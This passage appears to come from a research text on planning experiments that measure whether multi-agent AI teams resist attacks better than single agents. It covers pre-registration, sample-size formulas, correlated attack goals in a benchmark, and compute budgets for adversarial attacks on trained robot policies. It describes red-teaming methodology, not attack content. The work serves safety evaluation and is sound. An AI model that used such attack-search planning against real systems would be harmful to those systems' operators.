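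Before the experiment starts, both sides should register their predictions, the main outcome, the smallest difference that would matter and the rule for stopping the search for attacks. They could also divide the attacking, with proponents attacking the team and sceptics attacking the single agent, since each side has good reason to look for strong attacks on its target. Each side would have the same budget and could try to improve the other's attacks.

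### How many runs?

Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time against a single agent and 15% of the time against a group. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% *power*), and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The usual approximation for the number of runs in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.10 and 0.15:

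n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

The experiment therefore needs about 680 independent runs in each arm. Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 20% one takes only about 200 runs per arm, but distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300, which matters for models that resist most attacks. A defence gap is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences. If all the success rates are between 10% and 15%, detecting a gap of five percentage points takes about 1,370 runs in each of four conditions.

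Runs that reuse the same attack goals are not fully independent. MultiAgentDojo has 35 goals, so 680 runs would use each about 19 times. If results for the same goal have a correlation of 0.2, those runs contain about as much information as 145 independent ones. Using the same tasks and goals in both arms and comparing results pair by pair, as *ORBIT* does where it can, recovers some of the lost information, but writing more goals would help more.

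For experiments on trained robots, the number of separately trained victims matters most. Gleave and colleagues played 1,000 games for each pairing, which measures precisely how often one particular runner loses but gives little evidence about other runners trained the same way. The attackers' win rates against the three Sumo Humans victims (88%, 62% and 45%) have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, though three victims are too few to estimate it well. With that much variation, detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 74 victims in each arm, and a difference of 20 points about 19.

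Crossing the factors reduces the number of robots needed. With 20 robots of each of the 12 kinds, 80 robots have one policy and 80 have four, which is enough to detect an average effect of 10 points from dividing control. Detecting whether that effect depends on the view would take more robots.

The experiment would need 240 trained robots. Researchers would attack the sensors and the motors of every robot, and the messages of half of them, which makes 600 separate attacks. If they trained five attackers for each attack and kept the best, and training each attacker took eight hours on a four-core machine, 50 such machines could finish in 20 days.
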